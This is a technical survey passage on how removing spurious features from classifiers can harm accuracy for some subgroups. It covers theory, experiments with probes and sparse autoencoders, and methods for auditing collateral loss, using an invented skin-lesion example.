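Unlike an ideal model, a real one has to estimate the true probabilities from examples. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, distinguish three reasons why removing a shortcut can lower accuracy. The valid features may be too noisy or incomplete to determine the label, as in the ruler example. The removal may corrupt valid features, as a projection can. The third reason, which is their own contribution, is the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to select some solutions over others when many fit the training data equally well.

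They isolated this bias using a regression with one training example. Each input has two valid features, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and the target is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂. The shortcut is *s* = *z*₁ + α*z*₂, with α fixed. It adds no information because *z*₁ and *z*₂ determine it. In the training example, *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2.

Many sets of weights fit this example perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that the learner picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, because earlier work had found that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, tends towards such solutions. Without the shortcut, the learner gives *z*₁ a weight of 2 and *z*₂ a weight of 0. With the shortcut, it gives *z*₁ and *s* a weight of 1 each, which reduces the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Its prediction is then

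*z*₁ + *s* = 2*z*₁ + α*z*₂

The learner has in effect given *z*₂ a weight of α, although *z*₂ was zero in the only example. The true weight is 2, so the shortcut improves the estimate if α is between 0 and 4 and worsens it if α is outside that range. For example, removing the shortcut increases the error in this weight from 1 to 2 when α = 1, but reduces it from 3 to 2 when α = −1.

With more features, removing the shortcut can help some groups and harm others. Suppose a third valid feature also has a true weight of 2, and the shortcut is *z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃. A model that uses the shortcut gives *z*₂ its true weight of 2 but gives *z*₃ a weight of −2. Without the shortcut, both weights are 0. Removing it therefore harms groups whose members differ mainly in *z*₂ and helps groups whose members differ mainly in *z*₃.

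Proposition 1 in the paper states when the shortcut helps in general. Let θ hold the true weights of the valid features in the target and β their weights in the shortcut. The matrix Π keeps the part of an input that lies in directions covered by the training examples, *I* − Π keeps the rest, and Σ describes how much the test inputs vary in each direction. The learner gives the shortcut the weight

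*w* = θᵀΠβ / (1 + βᵀΠβ)

The model that uses the shortcut has the lower test error exactly when *w* has the same sign as θᵀ(*I* − Π)Σ(*I* − Π)β and

|*w*| < 2 |θᵀ(*I* − Π)Σ(*I* − Π)β| / βᵀ(*I* − Π)Σ(*I* − Π)β

In words, the shortcut helps if it agrees with the target in the same way in the directions that training did not cover as in those it did, and if its weight is small enough that the prediction does not overshoot. In the two-feature example, *w* is 1. If the test inputs vary equally in both directions, the right-hand side is 4/|α|, which again gives the range from 0 to 4.

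Removing a shortcut can lower accuracy even if the target and the shortcut depend on disjoint sets of valid features. Those features may still be correlated in a small training set, so the learner attributes part of the target to the shortcut. Balancing labels against shortcut values doesn't guarantee that removal is safe, because the weight *w* also depends on how similar the training examples are in their valid features. Khani and Liang proved that, with at least four valid features and fewer examples than features, any given labels and shortcut values fit some training set and pair of test sets for which removing the shortcut raises the error on one test set and lowers it on the other. The only exception is when the labels are a multiple of the shortcut values.

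Removing one shortcut can also increase the model's reliance on another. In one of their examples, two shortcuts each had a weight of 2/3, and removing one raised the other's weight to 1.

### Results on portraits, digits and comments

Khani and Liang tested whether similar effects occur outside linear regression. They trained small neural networks on 1,000 labelled CelebA portraits to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. One network also received a label for whether the person was wearing earrings. The other received only the photograph, so it lost the earring label but no part of the image. The figures are averages over 50 runs.

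| Subgroup | Share of portraits | Accuracy with earring label | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

Overall accuracy fell by one percentage point, but accuracy within subgroups changed by up to 26 points. It rose in the two subgroups where earrings predicted the wrong answer and fell in the two where they predicted the right one.

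The results were similar for Double-MNIST, which consists of pairs of handwritten digits placed side by side. The task was to name the left digit, and the shortcut was a label for the right digit, which matched the left one in 90% of pairs. Removing the shortcut lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.8% on matching pairs and rose from 53.4% to 64.1% on non-matching pairs. The test set contained the same 90% correlation as the training set, which favours the model with the shortcut. If the two digits were unrelated, only 10% of pairs would match. Reweighting the subgroup results to that share gives an overall accuracy of about 58% with the shortcut and 67% without it.

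The remaining experiment used Wikipedia comments that human raters labelled as toxic or not. Replacing 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", with a neutral token lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among toxic comments, the largest accuracy gap between terms fell from 70.1 to 28.4 points, but detection of toxic comments containing "gay" fell by 40 points. Part of this loss may come from removing valid information, because some comments are toxic when directed at one group but not another. Part may come from biased raters, who labelled as toxic even the statement that a user is gay.

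The digit experiment is the best evidence that inductive bias is a cause, because the gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew. But more data also helps a network extract the valid features more precisely, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of inductive bias from that of noisy features.

### Adversarial changes and self-training

Khani and Liang also give a strong argument for removal. Their Proposition 2 concerns an adversary who can change the shortcut's value within a fixed range but cannot change the valid features. In their regression setting, a model that uses the shortcut always has a higher worst-case error than the error of a model that does not. For any input, the adversary can choose a shortcut value that makes the first model's prediction equal to the second's, and can often choose one that makes it worse. In the experiments, choosing the worst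 value for each example lowered the accuracy of the model with the shortcut from 83.5% to 66.7% on the portraits, from 92.7% to 47.3% on the digits and from 90.1% to 74.9% on the comments. The accuracy of the models without the shortcut did not change.

Self-training can recover some of the accuracy lost when a shortcut is removed. A developer first trains a model with the shortcut and uses it to label a large set of unlabelled examples, then trains a second model without the shortcut on both the original and the new labels. In the linear setting, with enough unlabelled data, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first. In the two-feature example, it learns the weights 2 and α directly, so it does not react to changes in *s* but keeps any error in α.

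The second model reached 83.2% accuracy on the portraits, close to the original 83.5%. It was right on 58.7% of people who wore only earrings, almost as often as the model trained without the earring label. This was better than the theory predicted, since an exact copy of the first model would have been right on only 33.3% of this group. On the comments, self-training recovered only about half of the loss.

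Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, found a related trade-off in linear regression with a penalty on large weights. At the penalty strength that minimises error on data from the same source as the training data, a stronger penalty makes the model learn more of the spurious correlation. Weakening the penalty from that point would reduce the model's reliance on the correlation but increase its test error.

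### Causal structure and counterfactual invariance

The ruler was useful at one clinic and harmful at another because it had a different relationship to the diagnosis. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, used causal models to work out when a predictor can ignore such a feature without losing valid information. They call a predictor *f* counterfactually invariant to a feature *Z* if

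*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′))

for all values *z* and *z*′, where *X*(*z*) is the input as it would have been with *Z* set to *z*. For example, an invariant skin-cancer model would give the same answer for a lesion whether or not the photographer had laid a ruler beside it.

They divide the input into three parts according to what *Z* affects. In a lesion photograph where *Z* is the presence of a ruler, the first part is the lesion's colours and outline, which the ruler does not affect. The second is the ruler's own pixels, which depend on *Z* but have no causal connection to the disease. The third is the number of ruler marks that the lesion spans, which depends on both *Z* and the disease because it requires a ruler and reflects the lesion's size. An invariant predictor can use only the lesion's colours and outline.

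Invariance is harmless if the association between *Z* and the label is purely spurious, meaning that once you know *Z* and the part of the input it does not affect, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. Veitch and colleagues proved that in this case, under further conditions, the most accurate invariant predictor also has the best worst-case performance across all populations with the same causal structure and label frequencies. If the association is not purely spurious, an invariant predictor may discard information that is useful in every population, such as a lesion's size read from the ruler.

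A stronger guarantee holds when the association comes only from how someone selected the data. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) proves that the best invariant predictor can then be the most accurate predictor in the unselected population. In the skin-lesion case, this would apply if rulers were unrelated to malignancy among patients but the compilers of the dataset had favored malignant pictures that contained rulers. It would not apply if clinic staff measured suspicious lesions more often.

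Developers rarely have two photographs that differ only in *Z*, so they cannot test invariance directly. Veitch and colleagues derived statistical conditions that every invariant predictor must meet and that developers can check on ordinary data.

| How the data arise | What invariance requires |
|---|---|
| The label causes the input, as a disease changes a photograph | Predictions are independent of *Z* within each class |
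| The input causes the label, and a common cause links *Z* to the label | Predictions are independent of *Z* overall |
| The input causes the label, and selection creates a purely spurious link | Predictions are independent of *Z* within each class |

A penalty that enforces the wrong condition can destroy valid information. The chest X-ray results of He and colleagues are consistent with this. In that setting the disease changes the image, and equalising the averages within each diagnosis did much less harm than equalising them overall.

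Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties with BERT. In one experiment on Amazon reviews, they altered common words such as "the" to carry a spurious signal. The share of predictions that changed with the signal fell to 1.4% under the matching penalty and to 2.8% at best under the mismatched one, which greatly lowered accuracy when it was strong. In another experiment, models predicted whether readers would find a review helpful, and the shortcut was the review's sentiment. When the researchers reversed the correlation between the two at test time, the accuracy of an unpenalised model fell below chance. Models with the matching penalty were much more stable, but somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

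Even the matching penalty can discard too much, because the theory assumes that *Z* has no other link to the valid features. If clinicians measure a lesion because its pigment looks irregular, malignant lesions with rulers will have more irregular pigment on average than those without. A model that uses pigment correctly will score them higher, and a penalty that forces the scores to match will reduce its use of pigment.

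Whether balancing the data works also depends on causal structure. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, reweighted or resampled data to make the label and shortcut independent. They showed that this is not generally equivalent to cutting the causal link between the two, because it can also change other relationships in the data. Balancing worked on handwritten digits with a strip of coloured noise correlated with the label, raising accuracy from 71.7% to 88.0% on test images where colour and label were unrelated. It failed when the colour depended on both the digit and the unwanted factor, with 0% accuracy in the worst subgroup.

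On a task where the text determined the label (whether a review was helpful), a model trained with balancing scored 57.4% on data like its own training set, while a model trained without balancing scored 65.8% on data like its own. Schrouff and colleagues describe the difference as a large loss, but much of it may be accuracy that came from the shortcut. On reviews without the spurious correlation, the balanced model scored slightly higher, at 58.3% against 55.8%, and its accuracy in the worst subgroup was 39.9%, compared with 9.2% for the unbalanced model.

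### The dispute over balancing text data

In 2021, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed treating every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, since context can reverse the meaning of any word. In an ideal dataset, "amazing" would then be equally common in positive and negative reviews. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022), Schwartz and Stanovsky argued that this goal is insufficient and undesirable.

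They first object that balancing single words still leaves combinations of words correlated with the label. They give a toy training set with two positive texts, "very good" and "not bad", and two negative ones, "very bad" and "not good". Each word occurs equally often with each label, but a model can still memorise the pairs, and would then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words would prevent this, but it would also remove the information that a model needs to learn how "not" works. If the longest text has *n* words, balancing every combination of up to *n* words leaves nothing to learn, because each complete text is then equally common with every label.

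Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that balancing to a level between these extremes is desirable. Readers rely on default assumptions because most of what a text conveys is implicit. In 2022, the sensible answer to "who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden, unless the context pointed to another year or to a television drama. People are usually happy to receive a gift, although some gifts disappoint. Balancing away these regularities would keep a model from learning common sense and world knowledge. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social biases, such as links between gender and profession, where they agree that developers may not want a model to have a default.

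As alternatives to balancing, they recommend training data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, models that can decline to answer or ask for clarification, and less training on large labelled datasets. Their case is mainly conceptual. Their proof concerns complete balancing, which no practical dataset reaches, and they did not measure whether models trained on balanced data lose common sense. They acknowledge that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation.

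In a paper written at the same time, *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) recommended removing a narrower set of correlations, those in which a word predicts the label but changing the word would not change the label. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will predict a positive review, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Correlations alone cannot identify these cases. If half of all positive and half of all negative sentences contained a negation, "delicious" would not predict the label by itself, although it would still affect the meaning of every sentence containing it. Developers therefore need knowledge of the subject to decide which correlations are spurious.

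Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested a similar distinction between irrelevant and necessary features. A feature is necessary if changing it would probably change the label, even though it does not determine the label alone. They used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Their irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added mostly to neutral pairs. Their necessary feature was the word overlap between the two sentences.

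One experiment removed features from a language model's activations by repeatedly training a probe for each feature and projecting out the direction the probe used. Removing "!!" had little effect on accuracy, but removing word overlap caused a large drop. That drop may combine the loss of word overlap with the loss of other features along the deleted directions, and the experiment can't separate the two.

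Their results for balancing are less worrying than Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument suggests. After training on balanced data, a probe could still read word overlap from the model's activations with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 90.5% before. Balancing this necessary feature therefore did not erase it, but it also did not make the model equally good with and without the feature. A model trained only on balanced pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, which often required different knowledge.

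Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, proposed reducing a feature's influence to its true effect instead of to zero. They estimate how much the label would change if only the feature changed, then add training examples that teach the model an effect of that size. One test case was the numerical rating, such as "8/10", that some film reviews include. A rating can mislead a model when the text is clearly negative, but it helps when the text is ambiguous. In the table, "high" means a rating of 7, 8 or 9.

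| Treatment of the rating | Accuracy on all reviews | Average over four subgroups | Negative reviews with a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.0% | 56.3% | 5.8% |
| Deleted from the text | 78.7% | 76.8% | 79.4% |
| Effect reduced to the estimate | 89.4% | 63.4% | 15.3% |
| Effect reduced towards zero by the same method | 89.3% | 68.0% | 33.3% |

Deleting the rating lowered overall accuracy by about 10 points, because the rating agreed with the sentiment in 90% of reviews. Matching the rating's estimated effect avoided that loss, but the model misclassified most negative reviews with a high rating. Using the same method with a target effect of zero did equally well overall and better on the subgroups, so the estimated effect showed no advantage on these reviews. It did have a small advantage on a collection of online comments, where the feature was the word "kill" and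 accuracy was 79.7% with the estimated effect and 78.9% with zero. The method also uses one average effect for all texts, although the rating is more useful in some reviews than in others.

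## Auditing a correction by concept and by subgroup

A correction can help a model and harm it at the same time, so an audit has to break the change in accuracy into parts. The developer first labels the valid concepts that should survive, then compares the model before and after the correction in every subgroup. A reference model helps separate collateral loss from the loss of accuracy that depended on the shortcut. Finally, the developer repeats the comparison with control removals, which delete something other than the shortcut, to see how much harm any deletion of that size would do.

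### Labelling the valid concepts

People who know the task should write the list of valid concepts. For melanoma, it would include signs such as an uneven border and an irregular pigment network. Someone then labels each concept in the test images, ideally without seeing the model's answers.

The concepts most closely correlated with the artifact matter most in an audit, because the correction is most likely to damage them. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), which studies concept removal in image generators, notes that the usual tests cover concepts only weakly related to the removed one, so they miss damage to related concepts with similar shapes or contexts. Testing one concept at a time can also mislead. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found that individual features in language models usually responded to only one concept, but that changing a feature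 often affected many concepts.

The test set needs images of every combination of diagnosis, ruler and valid concept. Otherwise, an apparent effect on one concept may come from another concept correlated with it. When Rane and colleagues raised the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6 in simulations with known answers, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the irrelevant concepts grew 8- to 12-fold.

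### Comparing subgroups on the same cases

The following invented example uses the clinic from the previous section. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each subgroup, with the number of cases in brackets.

| Subgroup | Cases | Before correction | After correction | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, ruler | 120 | 90% (108) | 80% (96) | 85% (102) |
| Malignant, no ruler | 80 | 60% (48) | 65% (52) | 70% (56) |
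| Benign, ruler | 240 | 70% (168) | 80% (192) | 80% (192) |
| Benign, no ruler | 560 | 95% (532) | 92.5% (518) | 92.5% (518) |
| All malignant | 200 | 78% (156) | 74% (148) | 79% (158) |
| All | 1,000 | 85.6% (856) | 85.8% (858) | 86.8% (868) |

After the correction, the model's sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions it recognises, falls from 78% to 74%, and it misses eight more cancers. Overall accuracy still rises slightly, from 85.6% to 85.8%, because benign lesions are four times as common and the model classifies ten more of them correctly.

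Subgroup results also let a developer estimate accuracy at another clinic, if accuracy within each subgroup stays the same there. At a clinic where 20% of lesions were malignant, the correction would raise accuracy from 74% to 80% if every photograph contained a ruler, and lower it from 88% to 87% if none did.

With only 120 malignant lesions photographed with a ruler, chance has a large effect. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* cases is

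√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

An accuracy of 80% on 120 cases has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 87%. Comparing the intervals before and after the correction would waste information, because both models were tested on the same lesions. McNemar's test uses only the cases that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the correction did not affect accuracy, either model would be equally likely to be the correct one in each of these cases.

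The subgroup had a net loss of 12 correct answers, which can arise in different ways. If 14 answers went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.004. If 24 went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, it gives 0.07, which is weak evidence of a real change. An audit should therefore report both counts. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does something similar for a language model. Deleting a random direction reduced the number of test items that showed a certain behaviour from 21 to 19 out of 50. The outcome changed on four items, so three lost the behaviour and one gained it.

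The test treats both models as fixed. If retraining the model or estimating the ruler direction from different photographs could change the result, the developer should repeat the whole procedure several times. An audit with many subgroups and concepts will also produce some differences by chance, so the developer should choose the most important comparisons in advance and adjust the p-values for the number of tests.

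### Separating collateral loss with a reference model

In this example, the original model recognises 90% of malignant lesions with rulers, the corrected model recognises 80%, and the reference model recognises 85%. About 5 of the 10 points lost in this subgroup were therefore shortcut accuracy, and the other 5 are probably collateral loss.

A subgroup can suffer collateral loss even if its accuracy improves. Among malignant lesions without rulers, the correction raised accuracy from 60% to 65%, because the model no longer treated a missing ruler as evidence against cancer. The reference model reaches 70%, which suggests that the correction also stopped the model from using some valid signs of malignancy.

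A change of threshold cannot explain the gap, because the corrected model and the reference model have the same accuracy on benign lesions in both ruler groups. A model that calls fewer lesions malignant will miss more cancers even if it has lost no information, but it will also raise fewer false alarms, which would increase its accuracy on benign lesions. If the two models' accuracy on benign lesions differed, the developer could compare their AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, separately for photographs with and without rulers.

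The estimate of collateral loss is less certain than the estimate of the total change. The corrected and reference models differ by only 6 correct answers out of 120. If the reference model alone was right on 10 lesions and the corrected model alone on 4, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.18. At that rate of disagreement, the developer would need about 360 malignant lesions with rulers for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

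### Control removals

Deleting part of an activation can harm a model regardless of what that part represents. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore compared each removal with the deletion of the same number of random directions. They removed grammatical information from the language model BERT using INLP, which repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the direction the probe used, and then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

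They also tried to restore what they had removed by giving the model the correct grammatical labels as extra input and retraining the layers that follow the deletion. If accuracy returns, the missing labels can account for the damage; otherwise, the removal probably took other information too.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated both controls with gentler removal methods. One of these, mean projection, deletes the directions between class averages. The table shows the results for dependency labels, which describe each word's grammatical role. BERT's original accuracy was 94.1%.

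| Method | Directions deleted | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after random removal | Accuracy after restoring labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 87.1% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% | 96.6% |

INLP almost destroyed BERT's ability to predict words, but random deletions did even more damage, so INLP's result is no evidence that BERT needed the dependency labels. Mean projection and LEACE did much more damage than their random controls, and restoring the labels repaired it. The controls revealed a fault in INLP that accuracy after removal could not have shown.

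Random directions are a much weaker control when the correction deletes only one direction. The expected squared cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. With 512 dimensions, deleting a random direction would therefore lower the task score from the earlier theory section by only 0.2% on average, while deleting a direction whose cosine with the task is 0.6 would lower it by 36%. Across 472 concept-model pairs in *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), deleting a concept's own direction removed an average of 66.3% of the separation between examples with and without the concept, while deleting random directions removed about as much as the formula predicts.

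A random direction also usually accounts for less of the variation in the activations than a learned one. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a learned direction accounted for between 1.63% and 4.82% of the total variance, depending on the representation, while random directions averaged between 0.049% and 0.259%. Almost any meaningful direction would therefore look important compared with a random one.

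A better control matches how much the correction changes the model. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) deletes randomly chosen features until the deleted part of the activation is as large as in the real removal. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), which adds directions to a language model instead of deleting them, uses two further controls: one estimates a direction from the same examples with their labels shuffled, and the other matches how much the change disrupts the model's output on unrelated prompts. The real directions shifted the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the shifts from all the controls stayed near zero.

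Developers can also delete the direction for an unrelated concept, estimated in the same way as the ruler direction. In the invented clinic, the unrelated concept could be the lesion's location on the body, if location does not help predict the diagnosis. If deleting it lowered accuracy on malignant lesions with rulers by 4 points, most of the 5-point collateral loss might be general damage, and a gentler projection might avoid it. If accuracy stayed the same, the loss would more likely come from valid features that overlap with the ruler direction.

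The restoration test also works for a shortcut. The developer gives the corrected model a label for the presence of a ruler and retrains its later layers. Accuracy that does not return is likely to be collateral loss. The original model should receive the same label and retraining, because both can improve a model for other reasons. When Elazar and colleagues removed and then restored broad parts of speech, accuracy was 97.3%, above the original 94.1%. Adding labels to an unedited model and retraining it also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Retraining may also repair some collateral loss, so this test can underestimate the damage in a model whose later layers will stay frozen.

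### Measuring what happens to each concept

Subgroup accuracy shows where a correction does harm, but not which valid concept it damaged. To find out, developers commonly train a probe for each concept and measure its accuracy before and after the correction. The result depends on whether they retrain the probe after the correction, because a retrained probe can detect the concept in any form that type of probe can read, while a frozen probe can detect it only along the directions it originally learned. If the model's later layers are also frozen, the frozen probe better approximates what those layers can still use, although they may read the concept from other directions.

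Accuracy can miss a partial loss because it registers only changes that cross the probe's threshold. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) instead measures how far the probe's probabilities move:

selectivity = 1 − *d*(*p*, *q*)/*m*(*p*)

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities before and after the change, *d* is the total variation distance between them, and *m*(*p*) is the largest possible distance from *p*. For a concept that is either present or absent, *d* is the absolute change in the probability that it is present. Suppose a probe's probability of irregular pigment falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The probe still predicts "present", so accuracy does not change, but selectivity falls from 1 to 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67.

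A correction that does nothing has perfect selectivity. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) therefore combines selectivity with completeness, which measures how fully the intervention changed its target. It uses their harmonic mean, which is low if either value is low. The combined score is useful for ranking methods, but an audit of collateral loss should report selectivity separately, because the combined score also depends on how much of the shortcut remains.

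A concept can stay readable in a model's activations without influencing the main task. Elazar and colleagues could predict with 85% accuracy from BERT's last layer whether a word started a phrase, but removing this information did not make word prediction worse. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both this mismatch and its reverse in image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the activations that represented objects, but altering these parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, altering them changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count.

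A probe may also detect a correlate of the concept rather than the concept itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that uses word frequency instead. In the skin-lesion case, a probe for irregular pigment might detect uneven borders. Its accuracy could then stay high after a correction destroyed the pigment information, or fall because the correction damaged the border information.

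*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested how much these problems matter in a language model, using a probe that predicts whether a statement is true. It used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each of the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Deleting an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%.

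The audit should therefore also measure how the model's output responds to each concept. A developer can edit an image so that only the pigment network changes, then record how much the melanoma score changes in the model before and after the correction. If such edits are impractical, the developer can compare average scores for lesions with and without irregular pigment within each subgroup. If the difference shrinks from 2 points on the model's scale to 1 after the correction, the response has halved. This measure reflects what the model uses, but comparing averages can also pick up other features that accompany the pigment, and an unrealistic edit can itself change the score. A correction can also make the response too strong, as SPLICE sometimes did with the Llama models.

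Finally, the developer can measure accuracy on the cases that show the concept. Suppose 60 of the 120 malignant lesions with rulers have irregular pigment, and these account for 11 of the net loss of 12 correct answers. This would suggest that the correction damaged the pigment concept. However, lesions with irregular pigment may also have uneven borders, which could explain the loss instead. Accuracy also may not change even if the concept is damaged, because the model may compensate with other features. The groups are also small, so the estimates are imprecise. At 80% accuracy on 60 cases, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points.

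### MANCE and the choice of control concepts

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar compared methods of erasing concepts in 119 settings and measured the effect on other concepts in each. Their own method trains a nonlinear probe for the unwanted concept and moves each activation in small steps that make the concept harder to predict. Each step follows only directions in which similar unedited activations already vary. They expected this restriction to protect other concepts, including unlabelled ones. The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and another projection.

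The language experiments covered 13 models and three concepts, giving 39 settings. Each unwanted concept had a control concept that should survive. The control was the person's profession for gender in biographies, the answer's helpfulness for the safety of a chatbot's answer, and the preferred answer for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user.

The other 80 settings used CelebA portraits and the image model CLIP. Avitan and colleagues erased each of 40 face attributes and measured the damage on two sets of controls, the five attributes most correlated with the erased one and the five least correlated. For "male", the most correlated controls included lipstick, heavy makeup and the absence of a beard, and the least correlated included narrow eyes and pale skin. They trained new probes on the original and edited activations and defined damage as the average drop in accuracy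 across the five controls.

The table shows how many of the 40 attributes each method could erase without exceeding a damage limit of 1 or 3 percentage points. The last column gives the average accuracy of a new nonlinear probe for the erased attribute, in points above a constant guess. The average is over the attributes counted in the column before it.

| Method | Least correlated controls, 1-point limit | Most correlated controls, 1-point limit | Most correlated controls, 3-point limit | Erased attribute still readable |
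|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 39 | 20 | 37 | 6.2 |
| Obliviator | 15 | 2 | 15 | 0.0 |
| MANCE++ | 39 | 19 | 34 | 2.6 |

LEACE met the 1-point limit for 39 attributes with unrelated controls but for only 20 with correlated controls, so an audit that used only unrelated controls would have made it look almost harmless. Obliviator, the nonlinear method of Akbari and colleagues, erased attributes completely when it stayed within the limits, but it rarely stayed within them with correlated controls. MANCE++ damaged the controls about as often as LEACE did but removed more of the target.

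These results are too noisy to separate small differences near the 1-point limit. Each CelebA test set had only 300 images, so one point is three images for each control. In the language experiments, LEACE sometimes appeared to improve the controls. In Gemma 3 12B, for example, accuracy for helpfulness rose by 3.8 points after LEACE removed safety. Since a projection cannot add information, part of the change must come from chance variation in how well each probe trained. Avitan and colleagues also chose the best editing step for each iterative method using the same test cases on which they reported the results. This favours MANCE++ and Obliviator over LEACE, which produces only one result.

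Averaging over five controls can hide serious damage to one of them. The retrained probes measure whether the information is still available, not whether an existing classifier would use it. For a medical model, a developer would still need to compare subgroups on the main task.

### Deletion tests in SAEBench

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced two tests that delete one concept and measure the effect on others. They designed the tests to compare sparse autoencoders and used them on more than 200. A good sparse autoencoder should represent each concept with a few features of its own, so that deleting those features leaves other concepts intact.

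Their spurious correlation removal test starts with biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. They train a probe to distinguish these two groups, so it learns to use both profession and gender. They then delete the features most strongly associated with gender and, without retraining the probe, test whether it can identify the profession in a balanced set. The score is

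(*A*ₐ − *A*₀)/(*A*ᵣ − *A*₀)

where *A*₀ is the biased probe's accuracy before the deletion, *A*ₐ its accuracy afterwards, and *A*ᵣ the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. That last probe plays the role of a reference model. For example, if accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and the reference reaches 95%, the score is 15/35, or 0.43.

A low probe score after the deletion could mean either that some gender information remains or that the deletion removed gender completely and damaged profession information as well. Subgroup results could help distinguish these cases. The probe should do better on female nurses than on male nurses if gender still influences it, and poorly on both if the deletion damaged profession information.

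The other test, targeted probe perturbation, measures collateral loss more directly. Karvonen and colleagues train separate probes for several professions, delete the features most important for one of them, and record how far each probe's accuracy falls. The score is the fall for the targeted profession minus the average fall for the others. If accuracy falls by 30 points for dentists, the targeted profession, and by an average of 4 points for the others, the score is 0.26. Falls of 46 and 20 points would give the same score, so an audit should report the damage to the other concepts separately.

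In the range of settings researchers usually use, a hierarchical design called Matryoshka performed best on both tests. Most other designs got worse at removing spurious correlations as their number of features grew. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that larger autoencoders split a concept into narrower features, so deleting a fixed number of them removes less of the concept. But the pattern persisted when they deleted more features.

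In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) concluded that researchers should stop using either test to evaluate autoencoders. Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, built artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained 35 autoencoders on them. With 10 features deleted, the spurious correlation test ranked 11 of these autoencoders above a perfect one that used the true features. With 500 deleted, its scores correlated at −0.64 with how closely the autoencoders matched the true features, so better autoencoders tended to score worse.

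The perturbation test did no better. With 10 deleted features, its scores barely correlated with the same measure of quality. In a real language model, repeated runs on the same autoencoder with 50 deleted features averaged 0.094, and Chanin calculated that the scores of two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.083 to show a reliable difference. Researchers kept using both tests, for example in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), published six months later.

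Chanin's results are about ranking autoencoders, so they do not rule out measuring the damage that one correction does to other concepts. But they show that such measurements need repeated runs and that the conclusion should not depend on an arbitrary choice of how many features to delete.

### Imperfect reference models

The estimate of collateral loss is only as reliable as the reference model. In the invented clinic, the estimated loss would fall from 5 points to 2 if the reference model's accuracy on malignant lesions with rulers were 82%, and rise to 8 if it were 88%.

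Balancing the training data can make the reference model too weak. If the training set has the same proportions as the clinic, making rulers equally common among benign and malignant lesions means discarding half of the benign images or 43% of the malignant ones. A model trained on the smaller set may miss valid signs that the original model had learned, which would make the correction look less harmful than it is. Retraining the original model on an unbalanced set of the same size would show how much accuracy is lost from having fewer images. Reweighting keeps every image but relies heavily on the few with rare combinations of ruler and diagnosis.

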